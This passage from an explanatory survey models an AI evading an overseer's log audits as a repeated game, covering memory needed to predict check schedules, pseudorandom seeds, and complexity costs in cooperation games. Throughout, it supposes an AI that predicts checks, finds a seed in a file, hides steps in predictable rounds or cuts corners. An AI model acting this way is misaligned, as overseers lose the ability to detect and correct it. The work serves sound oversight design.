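In state 1, the AI guesses that the overseer always reads A. If the overseer alternates starting with A, this guess is right in the first round and wrong in the second. The AI then cycles between states 2 and 3, which match the order A, B. If the overseer alternates starting with B, the guess is wrong in the first round, and the AI enters the same cycle, which matches because A comes next. If the overseer always reads B, the guess in state 2 is also wrong, and the AI moves to state 4 and stays there. The overseer finds at most two steps in the whole game.

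The general construction works like the machine for an unknown starting state described earlier, except that each block of n states is now a copy of a different rule, with the AI's best replies written in. The designer of the AI's machine can again work out in advance where each block has to start:

1. Number all the rules, and start with a block that beats the first.
2. Simulate the next rule on the list against the part of the machine built so far. If it behaves exactly like an earlier rule, the existing blocks already beat it.
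3. Otherwise, find the first round in which it departs from every earlier rule, and note the state it enters next.
4. Add a block that plays against the rule from that state on, and make the failed prediction lead there. This doesn't disturb the play against earlier rules, because none of them ever triggers the new link.

Let |I| be the number of actions the overseer can choose from and |J| the number the AI can choose from. There are n possible starting states, |I|ⁿ ways to assign an action to each state, and n^(n|J|) transition tables. Each rule adds at most one block of n states, so the AI needs no more than

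m = n² × |I|ⁿ × n^(n|J|)

states. For a ten-state overseer in the audit, that is about 10²⁵ states, or 83 bits. The AI pays for each failed guess with a catch, which the long-run average ignores.

### Why listing every rule is wasteful

There are about 10²⁴ ten-state rules, but most of the differences between them don't matter to the AI. An AI that has guessed right never gets caught again, so it doesn't need the part of the table that covers what the overseer does after a catch. Makarov removes this part, which leaves a chain of states that runs into a loop, with a log for the overseer to read in each state. Makarov calls this a device and shows that there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺² × n devices with up to n states, or under 41,000 for n = 10.

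This saving creates a problem, because Ben-Porath's designer used the discarded part of the table to work out the true rule's current state after a failed guess. Without it, the designer can't tell which device the AI should try next. Makarov solves this by including many copies of each device and arranging them all in random order in one large circle. Whenever the AI starts on a new device, the overseer's machine is in one of n states, and there is some chance that the device fits that state. With enough copies, the probability that a random order fails against a given rule is so small that the sum of these probabilities over all rules is below 1. At least one order must therefore beat every rule. The proof doesn't identify that order, so it shows how much memory the AI needs but not how to build the machine.

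For n = 10, the argument requires 2,220 copies of each device. There are fewer than 40,960 devices, each with at most ten states, so the machine has at most about 9 × 10⁸ states, and 30 bits are enough to store its current state.

The AI needs less memory if it also randomizes and accepts a small risk of failure. In Neyman's construction, the AI guesses the overseer's next n readings by tossing coins. As long as every guess is right, the overseer's next state depends only on its present one, so an n-state machine must return to an earlier state within n rounds and repeat itself from there. The AI therefore also guesses the point to which play will loop back. Whatever state the overseer's machine is in, a complete guess is right with probability at least 1/(n × 2ⁿ). If the AI's machine contains 5n × 2ⁿ random guesses, the chance that all of them fail is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent. For n = 10,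 this takes 51,200 guesses of ten states each, or 512,000 states, which fit into 19 bits. Saving memory again means more catches, since the AI may need about 10,000 guesses on average. The majority vote described earlier limits the catches to 79 but needs far more memory.

Makarov also proves that no deterministic machine can do this with far fewer than 2ⁿ states. In the four-state example, once the AI has found the right reply, it goes round a loop of states without getting caught. Two loops can't share a state, because a state on a loop determines all the AI's later moves unless it gets caught. "Always A" requires a loop of one state, "always B" another, and the alternating schedules a loop of two, so the machine needs at least four states. For general n, there are about 2ⁿ/n lists of n readings that are neither repetitions of a shorter list nor rotations of one another. Each requires a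 separate loop of at least n states, for a total of about 2ⁿ. For n = 10, there are 99 such lists, which require 990 states, and counting the shorter lists raises the minimum to 1,966.

The table compares these figures, and adds the number of bits for an overseer with 1,000 states.

| AI's machine | States for n = 10 | Bits for n = 10 | Bits for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath: go through all rules | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 83 | about 21,000 |
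| Makarov: go through all devices | 9.1 × 10⁸ | 30 | about 1,050 |
| Neyman: random guesses, with a failure rate below 1 percent | 512,000 | 19 | about 1,020 |
| Minimum for one machine that always succeeds | 1,966 | 11 | about 1,000 |

The last three rows differ by factors that grow only polynomially with n. These factors matter a lot for a ten-state rule, but for a thousand-state rule they add only about 5 percent to the AI's memory.

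### How a random list protects the overseer

In Ben-Porath's second theorem, the overseer follows a randomly chosen schedule. Before play begins, the overseer tosses a fair coin n times, writes down the resulting list of readings, and then works through the list again and again. (In games where the best lottery is not 50:50, the coin is biased accordingly.)

On the first pass through the list, the AI can't do better than chance. On later passes it might, if it has recorded some of the earlier readings. But it can carry information from one pass to the next only in its state, and the proof relies on this limit.

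Take any AI machine with m states, and suppose that it begins a pass in a particular state, chosen without regard to the list. Each reading is then equally likely to match or miss the AI's hiding place, whatever the AI does, so the number of steps the overseer finds has the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses. The chance that this number falls below (1/2 − ε)n is at most

e^(−2ε²n)

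In reality, the AI may have steered itself into whichever state suits the list best. But it has only m states to choose from. The chance that even one of them suits the list that well is at most

m × e^(−2ε²n)

If this number is small, the overseer almost certainly has a list that works against every state the AI could be in, and therefore on every pass. The number is small whenever ln m is well below 2ε²n. If ln(m)/n tends to 0 as n grows, this condition is met for any fixed ε once n is large enough. This version of the proof follows Neyman, who shortened Ben-Porath's argument by using Azuma's inequality, a general bound on how far the total winnings from a series of fair bets can get from zero.

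For example, suppose the overseer draws a list of 10,000 readings and the AI has 60 bits of memory, or about 10¹⁸ states. With ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0002. So with more than 99.9 percent probability, the overseer finds at least 45 percent of the steps on every pass, however long the game goes on.

The theorem covers any AI whose number of states is a polynomial in n. An AI with n² or even n¹⁰⁰ states gains nothing in the limit, although for n¹⁰⁰ the limit is only informative when n is very large. Ben-Porath extends the result to other measures of complexity, as long as converting between them and numbers of states doesn't inflate the numbers too much.

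Giving the AI a clock doesn't help it either. Neyman points out that the proof still works if the AI's table changes from round to round without the changes counting toward its memory limit, provided the AI distinguishes at most m cases in any round. The AI would then always know its place in the overseer's list, but it would still have to remember the entry at that place.

An overseer with far more states than the AI doesn't need to pick its rule at random. Neyman proves that if n grows faster than m log m, some single list of n readings secures nearly the full value against all m-state machines at once. In the audit, there are about 10²⁴ AI machines with ten states. The same bound shows that, for a random list of 2,765 readings, the chances of each machine holding the overseer below 40 percent on some pass add up to less than 1. So there is a list of this length against which no ten-state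 AI can hold the overseer below 40 percent on any pass. The overseer could publish this list, because a ten-state AI has too little memory to follow it.

### The exact threshold

Ben-Porath's theorems leave a wide gap. The overseer is safe if log m is small compared with n, and loses the benefit of the lottery if log m is about n log n. Neyman's random guesses narrowed the gap from above, since they need only slightly more than |I|ⁿ states. Neyman and Spencer then found the exact condition under which the AI can hold the overseer to the predicted payoff whatever the payoffs of the game are:

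lim inf (log m)/n ≥ min(log |I|, log |J|)

In the limit of large n, log m must be at least n times the smaller of the two logarithms. Both players in the audit have two actions, so the threshold is 2ⁿ states, or one bit of AI memory for each state of the overseer's machine.

The smaller number of actions matters because the AI only needs to know how to respond, not exactly what the overseer will do. If the overseer has ten kinds of check but the AI has two moves, the AI can guess a sequence of its own replies. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n replies, compared with 10ⁿ sequences of n checks. In some games with the same numbers of actions, the AI needs less memory than the threshold, and Neyman and Spencer leave open how much less in each case.

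The overseer's prospects don't suddenly improve when the AI falls just short of the threshold. If the AI has about 1.999ⁿ states in matching pennies, the overseer does better than the predicted payoff, but only slightly. This is because an AI that can put up with a few catches has many more acceptable guesses. If it accepts mistakes in a share x of the n rounds, then for each sequence of replies that is right throughout, there are about 2^(H(x)n) acceptable ones, where

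H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For x = 0.01, H(x) is about 0.08. Allowing 1 percent of mistakes thus makes a random guess about 2^(0.08n) times as likely to succeed, and the AI needs correspondingly fewer guesses. Against an overseer who reacts to catches, every mistake may also change what the overseer does next. Neyman and Spencer's proof deals with this by counting only sequences whose mistakes are few and far apart, and by letting the AI repeat a stretch of play that contains hardly any.

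### What is a partial memory worth?

Suppose the AI's machine has 2^(θn) states, with θ between 0 and 1, so that it has θ bits of memory for each state of the overseer's machine. For an overseer who follows a schedule, Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)*, gives a complete answer. As n grows, the overseer's average tends to

v(θ) = maxₚ min_Q E_Q[g(i, j)]

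Here g(i, j) is the overseer's payoff from action i against the AI's action j, and p is the lottery from which the overseer draws each entry of the list. Q ranges over all correlations between the AI's moves and the overseer's in which the AI's move carries at most θ bits of information about the overseer's move. So θ bits of memory per entry give the AI θ bits of knowledge about each reading. The result stays the same if the AI also has a clock and can toss coins.

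In the audit, the best p is a fair coin, and the formula reduces to 1 − H(f) = θ, where f is the share of steps the overseer finds.

| AI's memory in bits per entry of the list | Share of steps the overseer finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 | 0% |

The first bits of memory help the AI most. With a tenth of the memory needed to store the list, it avoids more than a third of the catches.

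An AI with half a bit of memory per entry does better to store a rough version of the whole list than to memorise half of it and guess the rest, which would let the overseer find a quarter of all steps. For a long list of n entries, about 2^(n/2) well-chosen sequences are enough for every possible list to agree with at least one of them in about 89 percent of its entries. The AI tries these sequences in turn until one works well enough, and then keeps to it.

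Nobody seems to have found the corresponding formula for an overseer who reacts to what the AI does. It isn't even known whether the overseer's average always converges when θ is strictly between 0 and the threshold. Neyman conjectured in 1997 that it converges for every θ with at most one exception, and that the limit is continuous in θ everywhere else. Neyman and Spencer ruled out a jump at the threshold, but no later work appears to have settled the rest. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) solves the corresponding problem for bounded recall, giving an explicit formula for the limit in terms of the one-round game, the number of rounds and the two players' recall.

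### An exponential gap can be a few bytes

Each entry the overseer adds to a random list doubles the number of states the AI needs, which takes only one more bit of memory. A list of a million readings therefore fits in 125 kilobytes, whether the overseer or the AI stores it.

Against a schedule, the AI can record the overseer's readings during the first pass and look them up from then on, so it doesn't need any of the elaborate machines described above. For a list of ten readings, recording takes 1,023 states and replay takes 10,240, which together fit into 14 bits. The AI gets caught in about half of the first ten rounds and isn't caught after that.

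A secret list therefore protects the overseer if it is long compared with the AI's usable memory, or if the game ends before the list does. Having too many possible lists to search is not enough. An AI with one gigabyte of usable memory can store eight billion readings, or about 250 years of checks at one per second, so in practice the overseer can avoid reusing the list. A list for 100,000 checks takes 12.5 kilobytes, and an overseer who uses it only once finds half of the steps on average, even if the AI's memory is unlimited. This amounts to preparing fresh randomness in advance, and it requires that the AI never sees the list.

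### Strategic entropy

The number of bits in the overseer's lottery can overstate how unpredictable the overseer is. Suppose the overseer tosses ten coins before the game, and each coin settles how it will respond to one of ten possible opening moves by the AI. The lottery contains ten bits, but the AI makes only one opening move, so only one bit affects play. *Strategic Entropy and Complexity in Repeated Games* (Neyman and Okada, 1999) introduced a measure that accounts for this, called strategic entropy. The strategic entropy of a lottery over rules is the largest entropy that any opponent strategy can produce in the course of play. In the example, it is one bit. Neyman and Okada worked out how much a player with limited strategic entropy can guarantee against an unrestricted opponent, and applied the result to automata and bounded recall.

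The measure is useful because an overseer's strategic entropy limits the total uncertainty in its readings over the whole game. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available rules, which is about n log₂ n bits for n-state rules in the audit. Over T rounds, the readings can therefore contain on average no more than about (n log₂ n)/T bits of uncertainty each, a limit Gossner and colleagues call the information constraint. For a thousand-state overseer, the total is at most about 10,000 bits. Over a million rounds, that averages a hundredth of a bit per reading, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss, so an AI that remembers everything can predict nearly every reading.

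### Two overseers with a shared secret

A thousand-state overseer who follows a schedule uses only 1,000 of these 10,000 bits, one for each entry in the list. The rest are in the transition table. A machine that receives the same input every round uses only a small part of its table, but more varied inputs can lead it through its states in many different orders before it repeats.

Gossner and colleagues show that two small overseers can provide each other with these inputs. The overseers jointly draw their two n-state machines at random, without the AI knowing the result, and each machine then reacts to the other's moves. The machines can produce sequences that look random for a number of rounds proportional to n log n, whereas a machine on its own must repeat itself after n rounds. To exploit the overseers, the AI needs a memory that grows in proportion to n log n bits instead of n. If its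 memory grows more slowly, the overseers do as well in the limit as if they tossed a fresh shared coin in every round. If all three players have two actions each, an AI whose memory grows faster than 6n log₂ n bits can hold the overseers to what they would get if it foresaw all their moves. For two overseers with 1,000 states each, 6n log₂ n is about 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes.

The second overseer can be very simple if only the first one's moves affect the payoff. It can repeat a fixed sequence whose length is proportional to log n, which is enough for the first overseer's moves to reflect the randomness in its transition table. The sequence need not be secret, because it only serves as input for the first overseer to react to.

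Using the same random draw matters most when the overseers have to act together. Bavly and Peretz use a three-player version of matching pennies that corresponds to an audit with a two-person rule. A forbidden step counts as found only if both overseers open the log that contains it. If they toss separate coins to choose between two logs, they both open the right one a quarter of the time. If they share a coin, they always open the same log and find half of the steps.

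Overseers who draw their rules separately can still become coordinated during play, because they may respond to earlier rounds that the AI has forgotten. Bavly and Peretz show that the amount of coordination, measured in bits per round, is at most proportional to the ratio of the overseers' memory to the AI's, with both in bits. If the AI has 10,000 times as many bits as each overseer, this bound means the overseers find at most about 28 percent of the steps in the long run, barely more than the 25 percent they would find with separate coins. If the AI has only a fixed multiple of the overseers' memory, the overseers can stay almost fully coordinated in some games. Bavly and Peretz cite such a result for games with bounded recall in which one overseer has many interchangeable ways of making the same move.

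## How much randomness does an overseer need to stay unpredictable?

An overseer who draws a rule at random before the first round has only that rule to hide, and an AI with enough memory can learn it. The simplest defence is a one-state machine that tosses a fresh private coin every round, because the AI can't predict the next toss from earlier ones. In the two-log audit, this machine guarantees the overseer the value of the game, however much memory the AI has.

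To see why, let q be the probability that the AI hides its step in log A, given everything that has happened so far. The coin is independent of the AI's choice, so the overseer finds the step with probability

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

This is true in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the overseer finds half of the steps on average. By the bound used earlier for random lists, the chance of finding fewer than 48 percent of the steps over 10,000 rounds is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

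The proof holds even if the AI has unlimited memory and computing power and knows the overseer's program. The rule is also completely fixed, since the overseer never revises it or reacts to what the AI does. So in a game like the audit, an AI can exploit a fixed rule only if it can predict the overseer's next move. To find more than half of the steps, however, the overseer has to read more logs.

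A secret list drawn at random works as well as fresh coin flips only until the overseer has used every entry once. If an overseer draws 1,000 entries and reuses them for a million rounds, an AI that records them loses about 500 rounds in total, compared with about 500,000 against fresh coin flips.

### When random bits run short

An AI can exploit an overseer that has fewer than one random bit per round. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) uses the same scoring as the other papers on matching pennies, in which the AI scores +1 for a step that goes through and −1 for a step that the overseer finds. It shows that if the overseer has fewer than (1 − g)T random bits for T rounds, the AI has a deterministic strategy that scores at least g per round on average.

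The AI has to know how the overseer's program turns random bits into readings, but it doesn't have to know the bits. It predicts each reading with the majority vote described earlier for unknown rules, using every possible string of bits in place of every possible transition table. After each reading, it eliminates the strings that would have produced a different one.

The proof tracks a quantity that combines the AI's score with its knowledge:

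φ = (steps missed − steps found) − log₂(number of strings left)

Suppose that in some round a share p of the remaining strings, at least half of them, agree on the overseer's reading. The AI bets on this majority, so it gains 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, an expected gain of 2p − 1. The AI also learns which strings to rule out. A share p remains if the majority was right and a share 1 − p if it was wrong, so the logarithm of the number of remaining strings falls on average by H(p), the entropy of a coin with bias p. The expected rise in φ is therefore 2p − 1 + H(p).

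| Share of strings that agree (p) | Expected gain (2p − 1) | Bits learned (H(p)) | Rise in φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rise is never less than 1, because H is concave and so lies above the straight line between its values at p = ½ and p = 1. This means a reading gives away a full bit of the secret if the AI can't predict it, and gives nothing away only if the AI predicted it.

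φ starts at −(1 − g)T and rises by at least T on average over T rounds, so its final average is at least gT. The true string is always among those left, so the logarithm can't be negative, and the AI's score is at least φ.

Suppose a game has 1,000 rounds and the overseer has 600 random bits, so that g = 0.4. Then φ starts at −600 and ends at 400 or more on average. To finish at least 400 points ahead, the AI must get at least 700 steps past the overseer, which finds at most 300. The shortage of 400 bits therefore raises the AI's average evasion rate from 50 percent to at least 70 percent. In general, an overseer with b random bits can expect to find at most b/2 steps, as long as b is no larger than the number of rounds.

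The overseer can reach this limit by tossing a fair coin for 600 rounds and giving up on the other 400. Spreading the same randomness evenly over all 1,000 rounds is worse. A coin that chooses one log 85 percent of the time provides about 0.6 bits per toss, so 1,000 tosses use about 600 bits. But the AI would hide every step in the log that is checked less often, and the overseer would find only 15 percent of them.

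Neyman and Okada had already found the general formula in *Repeated games with bounded entropy* (2000), as *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* explains. Let U(γ) be the most that the overseer can guarantee in a single round with a lottery of at most γ bits. Over a long game with γ bits per round, the overseer can guarantee the value at γ of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. This value can be higher than U(γ) because the overseer can use a lot of randomness in some rounds and little in others. In the audit, varying the randomness this way raises the 15 percent to 30 percent.

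These averages overstate how well real checks would work, because the AI in the audit has to hide a step in every round. An AI that could choose when to act would behave well during the 600 random rounds and hide its steps in the 400 predictable ones, so the overseer would never catch it.

If the AI cares less about later rounds, the overseer needs only a limited number of random bits to deter it from investing in prediction, even in an endless game. Suppose each round is worth 1 percent less to the AI than the one before. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula, all the rounds after the 459th are then worth less to it in total than the first round alone, so after 459 coin tosses the AI has little left to gain from a predictable overseer. But the AI can still evade every check from round 460 on, which matters to an overseer who cares about late rounds as much as early ones.

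### Why a short seed can be enough

The AI can't carry out the majority strategy in practice, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 600 bits, far too many to list, and no general shortcut is known. Budinich and Fortnow point out that finding the exact majority is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. For example, if an overseer read log A whenever the secret bits satisfied some complicated formula, the AI would have to work out whether more than half of all possible strings satisfy it.

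Some programs are still easy to predict, such as one that repeats a short list, so the overseer needs one that is hard to predict for nearly every choice of the secret bits. Cryptographers call such a program a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long sequence that no efficient procedure can distinguish from coin tosses. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence.

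An efficient AI can't do noticeably better against such an overseer than against a real coin. If it could, there would be some round, say the fortieth, in which it escapes noticeably more than half of the time. Anyone could then use this AI to test sequences of unknown origin, by feeding it each sequence as the overseer's readings and noting whether it escapes in round 40. It would escape exactly half of the time with coin tosses and noticeably more often with the generator's output. Anyone could tell the two apart this way, so the generator would not be pseudorandom.

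In 1999, Johan Håstad and three colleagues published a proof that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A practical candidate is encrypting a fixed message with AES, a widely used cipher. The encryption is fast, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the key from the message and the result. If one-way functions don't exist, every efficient method of stretching a short seed fails some efficient test. By a 1982 theorem of Andrew Yao, an efficient predictor can then guess some entry from the earlier ones with better than even odds.

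Budinich and Fortnow combine these results to show that when both players must run in polynomial time, each can stay unpredictable in a game of T rounds with only T^δ random bits, for any δ above zero, if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = ½, that would be 1,000 bits for a million rounds. The theorem applies only when T is large enough, and the proof gives no threshold.

A 256-bit seed is common. The overseer can use it as an AES key, encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take the resulting bits as readings. Each encryption supplies 128 readings, so a million rounds require 7,813 encryptions. An ordinary computer finishes these in a fraction of a second.

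After about 300 rounds, almost certainly only one seed fits the readings that the AI has seen. An AI with unlimited computing power could find that seed, and if it used the majority vote, the overseer would catch it at most 256 times in the whole game. But an AI that tests 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years on average to find the seed. Unless the AI finds a better method, the overseer catches it about 500,000 times in a million rounds. An exponential number of states was enough for the random lists, but extra memory doesn't help here, because the AI can already store all the readings and only lacks the computing power to find the seed from them.

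In theory, the seed can be even shorter if the overseer has more computing power than the AI. Under a further assumption about the hardness of certain problems, Budinich and Fortnow show that a seed proportional to log T is enough when the AI's running time stays below a known power of T and the overseer's can exceed that power. Seeds this short are few enough that an AI with somewhat more time could try them all. A 40-bit seed has about 10¹² possible values, which an AI testing a billion per second could search in 18 minutes. An overseer with less computing power than the AI can't use this method.

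### Beyond matching pennies

Budinich and Fortnow asked whether their results extend to other games. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* shows that in every two-player zero-sum game where a single round requires randomness, the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If an overseer needs at least β bits of randomness to secure the value of one round, it uses at least βT bits in any equilibrium of the T-round game. For example, if the best strategy for one round is to check with probability 0.1, β is 0.47 bits, and a million rounds take about 59 kilobytes. An overseer who falls short by a fixed percentage gives the AI a fixed gain per round, whose size depends on the game.

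In a repeated zero-sum game, neither player can use promises or threats about later rounds to make the other accept a bad round, because each can always secure the value of the remaining rounds. In every round that can occur in equilibrium, the players must therefore play an equilibrium of that single round, with the full amount of randomness it requires.

Where both players can gain from cooperation, a single coin toss may be enough for a game of any length. The paper's example adds two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each scores 3 per round. A player who betrays a cooperating partner scores 6, but the partner can then punish, which holds the betrayer to −3 or less in every later round. In equilibrium, both cooperate until the last round, then each tosses a coin to play ordinary matching pennies, with an expected score of 0. Betrayal gains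 a player at most 3 extra points and loses them at least 3 in later rounds, so it never leaves them better off.

An overseer who relies on this equilibrium needs the AI to believe the threat of punishment, even though the punisher would also lose at least 3 points per round. The paper acknowledges that such threats may be empty. It notes that an equilibrium with little randomness and no empty threats exists if each player prefers one equilibrium of the single round to another.

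In some games that aren't zero-sum, a predictable player isn't exploitable. In another of the paper's examples, one player has a move that holds the other's payoff to 0 whatever the other does. Making this move every time takes no randomness, and the opponent gains nothing by foreseeing it. However, it usually leaves the predictable player with a payoff of −1 instead of 0.

The paper also proves that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient AI could beat any efficient overseer whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds in nearly every zero-sum game that requires randomness. The AI uses an algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum that learns to predict a source with a hidden secret from a number of observations proportional to the secret's entropy. The AI plays safe until the algorithm has a good prediction, then exploits that prediction in one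 round.

The proof guarantees the AI a gain in only one round, so its guaranteed average gain shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. With unlimited computing power, the AI would gain a fixed amount per round. It is an open problem whether an efficient AI could do the same if one-way functions don't exist, even in matching pennies. The paper also leaves open exactly which non-zero-sum games need only a few random bits.

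### Keeping the coin secret and following it

All these guarantees require that the AI can't see the next reading before it hides the step. A seed needs more protection than a coin, because anyone who obtains the seed knows every later reading, while a stolen record of past coin tosses doesn't help predict the next one. An AI that works on the same computer system as its overseer might find the seed in a file. Periodically replacing the seed with a new random one limits the damage, provided the AI can't read the new seed too.

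The overseer also has to follow the coin. People tend to think long runs look wrong and may be tempted to correct them. Suppose an overseer follows a fair coin but always switches logs after reading the same one three times in a row. This forced switch happens in one round out of seven, and an AI that has noticed the habit gets its step through in all of those rounds. Overall, the overseer finds 3/7 of the steps, or 43 percent. If the AI can choose when to act, it waits for these rounds and the overseer finds nothing.

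An overseer may see no reason to keep tossing the coin. As long as the AI hides its steps evenly between the logs, the overseer finds half of them under any reading schedule, so always reading log A appears to work just as well. But the AI can then adjust by hiding more steps in the other log. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass showed that if randomising lowers the players' utility, even rock-paper-scissors may have no equilibrium. When one player randomises evenly, the other does better by making the same move every time, which the first player can then exploit.

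A seed lets an outsider check whether the overseer followed the rule. Before play begins, the overseer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed, from which nobody can feasibly work out the seed. After the last round, the overseer reveals the seed, and an outsider can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and recompute every reading. An outsider can't check private coin tosses this way, because the overseer could write down results that never occurred. Two overseers under a two-person rule can also use the same seed to make sure they always open the same log.

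The remaining condition is that the generator is hard to predict. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P is different from NP. People trust particular ciphers because many attempts to break them have failed, and AI is now adding to those attempts. The schemes weakened with AI in 2026 include HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, and a shortened version of AES, both described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also reported that AI had weakened some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the schemes. None of the published attacks breaks a pseudorandom generator in common use, and the unnamed weaknesses are probably in public-key schemes, because the companies' remedy is to move faster to the post-quantum standards that replace those schemes.

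The attack on AES covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in its 128-bit version. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, expects the full cipher to hold, along with ChaCha, which many generators use. Aumasson argues that designers of such ciphers deliberately remove the mathematical structure that a human or AI attacker could reason about. An overseer who would rather not rely on these ciphers can go back to one true random bit per reading.

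## What happens to safeguards when memory is scarce or costly?

An overseer who can use a long secret list or a good cipher may still decide that part of the oversight rule isn't worth maintaining. In the theorems so far, players could use all their machine's states without charge. But a real safeguard takes staff, computing time or code that somebody has to maintain, even while idle. Rubinstein built this into the model by charging each player a small fee per round for every state of their machine, whether or not the machine ever enters it. The fee is so small that it only breaks ties, so each player wants the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, the one with the fewest states.

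The two-log audit can't show the effect of this fee. It has no equilibrium in deterministic machines even when memory is free, because whichever machine one player chooses, the other has a machine that beats it in every round. The fee matters in games where both players can gain from cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round the AI either works carefully or cuts corners, while the overseer either grants the resources that the AI has asked for or withholds them. Careful work and granting resources count as cooperation. With Rubinstein's payoffs, and the overseer's listed first, the game looks like this:

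| | AI cooperates | AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Overseer betrays | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

### Why tit for tat falls apart

Suppose both players use tit for tat, which takes two states.

1. Both start by cooperating and then copy each other, so each scores 2 in every round. Neither machine ever enters its punishing state.
2. A one-state machine that always cooperates would also score 2 against this AI. The overseer switches to it and saves a state.
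3. The AI now faces an overseer who never punishes. By always betraying, it scores 3 per round instead of 2, and it needs only one state to do so. The overseer's score falls to −1.
4. The overseer starts betraying too, which raises the score to 0. Both players now betray forever, and neither can gain by changing machines.

The two tit-for-tat machines are not in equilibrium, if only because the overseer wants to save a state. Grim trigger fails for the same reason. Chen notes that two machines that always cooperate with each other are never in equilibrium in this model, since each player could get the same result with a single state.

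### Punishments that survive

A punishing state survives only if the machine uses it. One way to ensure this is to punish in the opening round, before anyone has done anything wrong:

| State | Move | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | betray | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | cooperate | 2 | 1 |

If both players use this machine, they betray each other once and then always cooperate, for a long-run average of 2. Neither player could do as well with a one-state machine. One that always cooperates would score −1 in every round, because the other machine keeps betraying until its opponent betrays it. One that always betrays would alternate between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. So each player has to show that it can punish before the other will cooperate.

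Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, showed what every equilibrium must look like if the players choose their machines once, before the first round. Both machines must have the same number of states, because n states are enough for a best response to an n-state machine, and a player with more could always drop some without lowering their payoff. Play begins with an introductory phase, in which each machine passes through some of its states once. It then settles into a cycle in which each machine uses each of its remaining states exactly once per lap.

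The players also change their moves together, so if one makes the same move in two different rounds, the other does too. In the prisoner's dilemma, their moves therefore either match in every round or differ in every round. To see why moves change together, suppose the overseer plans to grant resources for three rounds and withhold them in the fourth, and the AI works carefully for two rounds, cuts corners in the third and returns to careful work in the fourth. The overseer doesn't need separate states to count the three rounds, because it can use the AI's lapse as the cue to withhold resources in the next round. Rubinstein describes this as a "free" service from one player to the other.

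### What if players can trim their machines during play?

The opening display protects the punishing state only until the display ends. From the second round on, neither machine needs state 1 again, so a player who is free to replace their machine will drop that state, and the other player can then exploit the simpler machine. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein therefore required that neither player want to change machines at any point. Every state then has to keep coming up. Under this condition, the players can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even if they punish each other at regular intervals to keep the punishing states in use.

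Suppose the overseer and the AI cooperate for nine rounds, betray each other in the tenth, and start again. The overseer has no spare states, so the harshest way it can punish an early betrayal is to bring the round of mutual betrayal forward. This doesn't deter the AI from betraying in the ninth round, because mutual betrayal comes next anyway. The AI therefore betrays in the ninth round of every cycle and raises its average payoff from 1.8 to 1.9 per round.

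More complicated cycles have the same weakness. At worst, a betrayal sends the overseer's machine to the point in the cycle where the AI's future payoff is lowest. The AI must be cooperating in the round just before that point, since otherwise its future payoff would be even lower one round earlier. If it betrays in that round instead, it gains a point and does no worse in later rounds, since cooperating would have led to the same point in the cycle.

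Two patterns remain. Either both players betray forever, or they take turns, with one cooperating while the other betrays. With equal turns, each player averages 1, half of what lasting cooperation would give. Turn-taking is stable because if one player doesn't cooperate when its turn comes, the other keeps betraying until it does. Each machine already has a betraying state for its own turns to betray, so this threat requires no extra states.

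### How much depends on the price?

These results depend on which kinds of complexity the players try to avoid. *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity* (Banks and Sundaram, 1990) counts a machine's transitions as well as its states. Transitions reflect how closely a player has to monitor the other. Players compare payoffs first, then states, then transitions. In equilibrium, each state has only one successor, so each machine follows a fixed schedule whatever the other does. Betraying a player on a fixed schedule doesn't affect any later round, so each move has to be the best reply to the other player's move in the same round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only constant betrayal. The two-state machine that punishes in the opening round is no longer used in equilibrium, because its owner needs fewer transitions if it ignores the other player's moves.

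Chen models more cautious players. In a "lean" equilibrium, a player drops a state only if the other player would still have no reason to change strategy afterwards. An overseer who thinks this far ahead keeps the punishing state of grim trigger, because without it the AI would start to betray. Tit for tat stays intact for the same reason. Chen also proves that, under mild conditions, players who start from any ordinary equilibrium can reach a lean one by simplifying their strategies.

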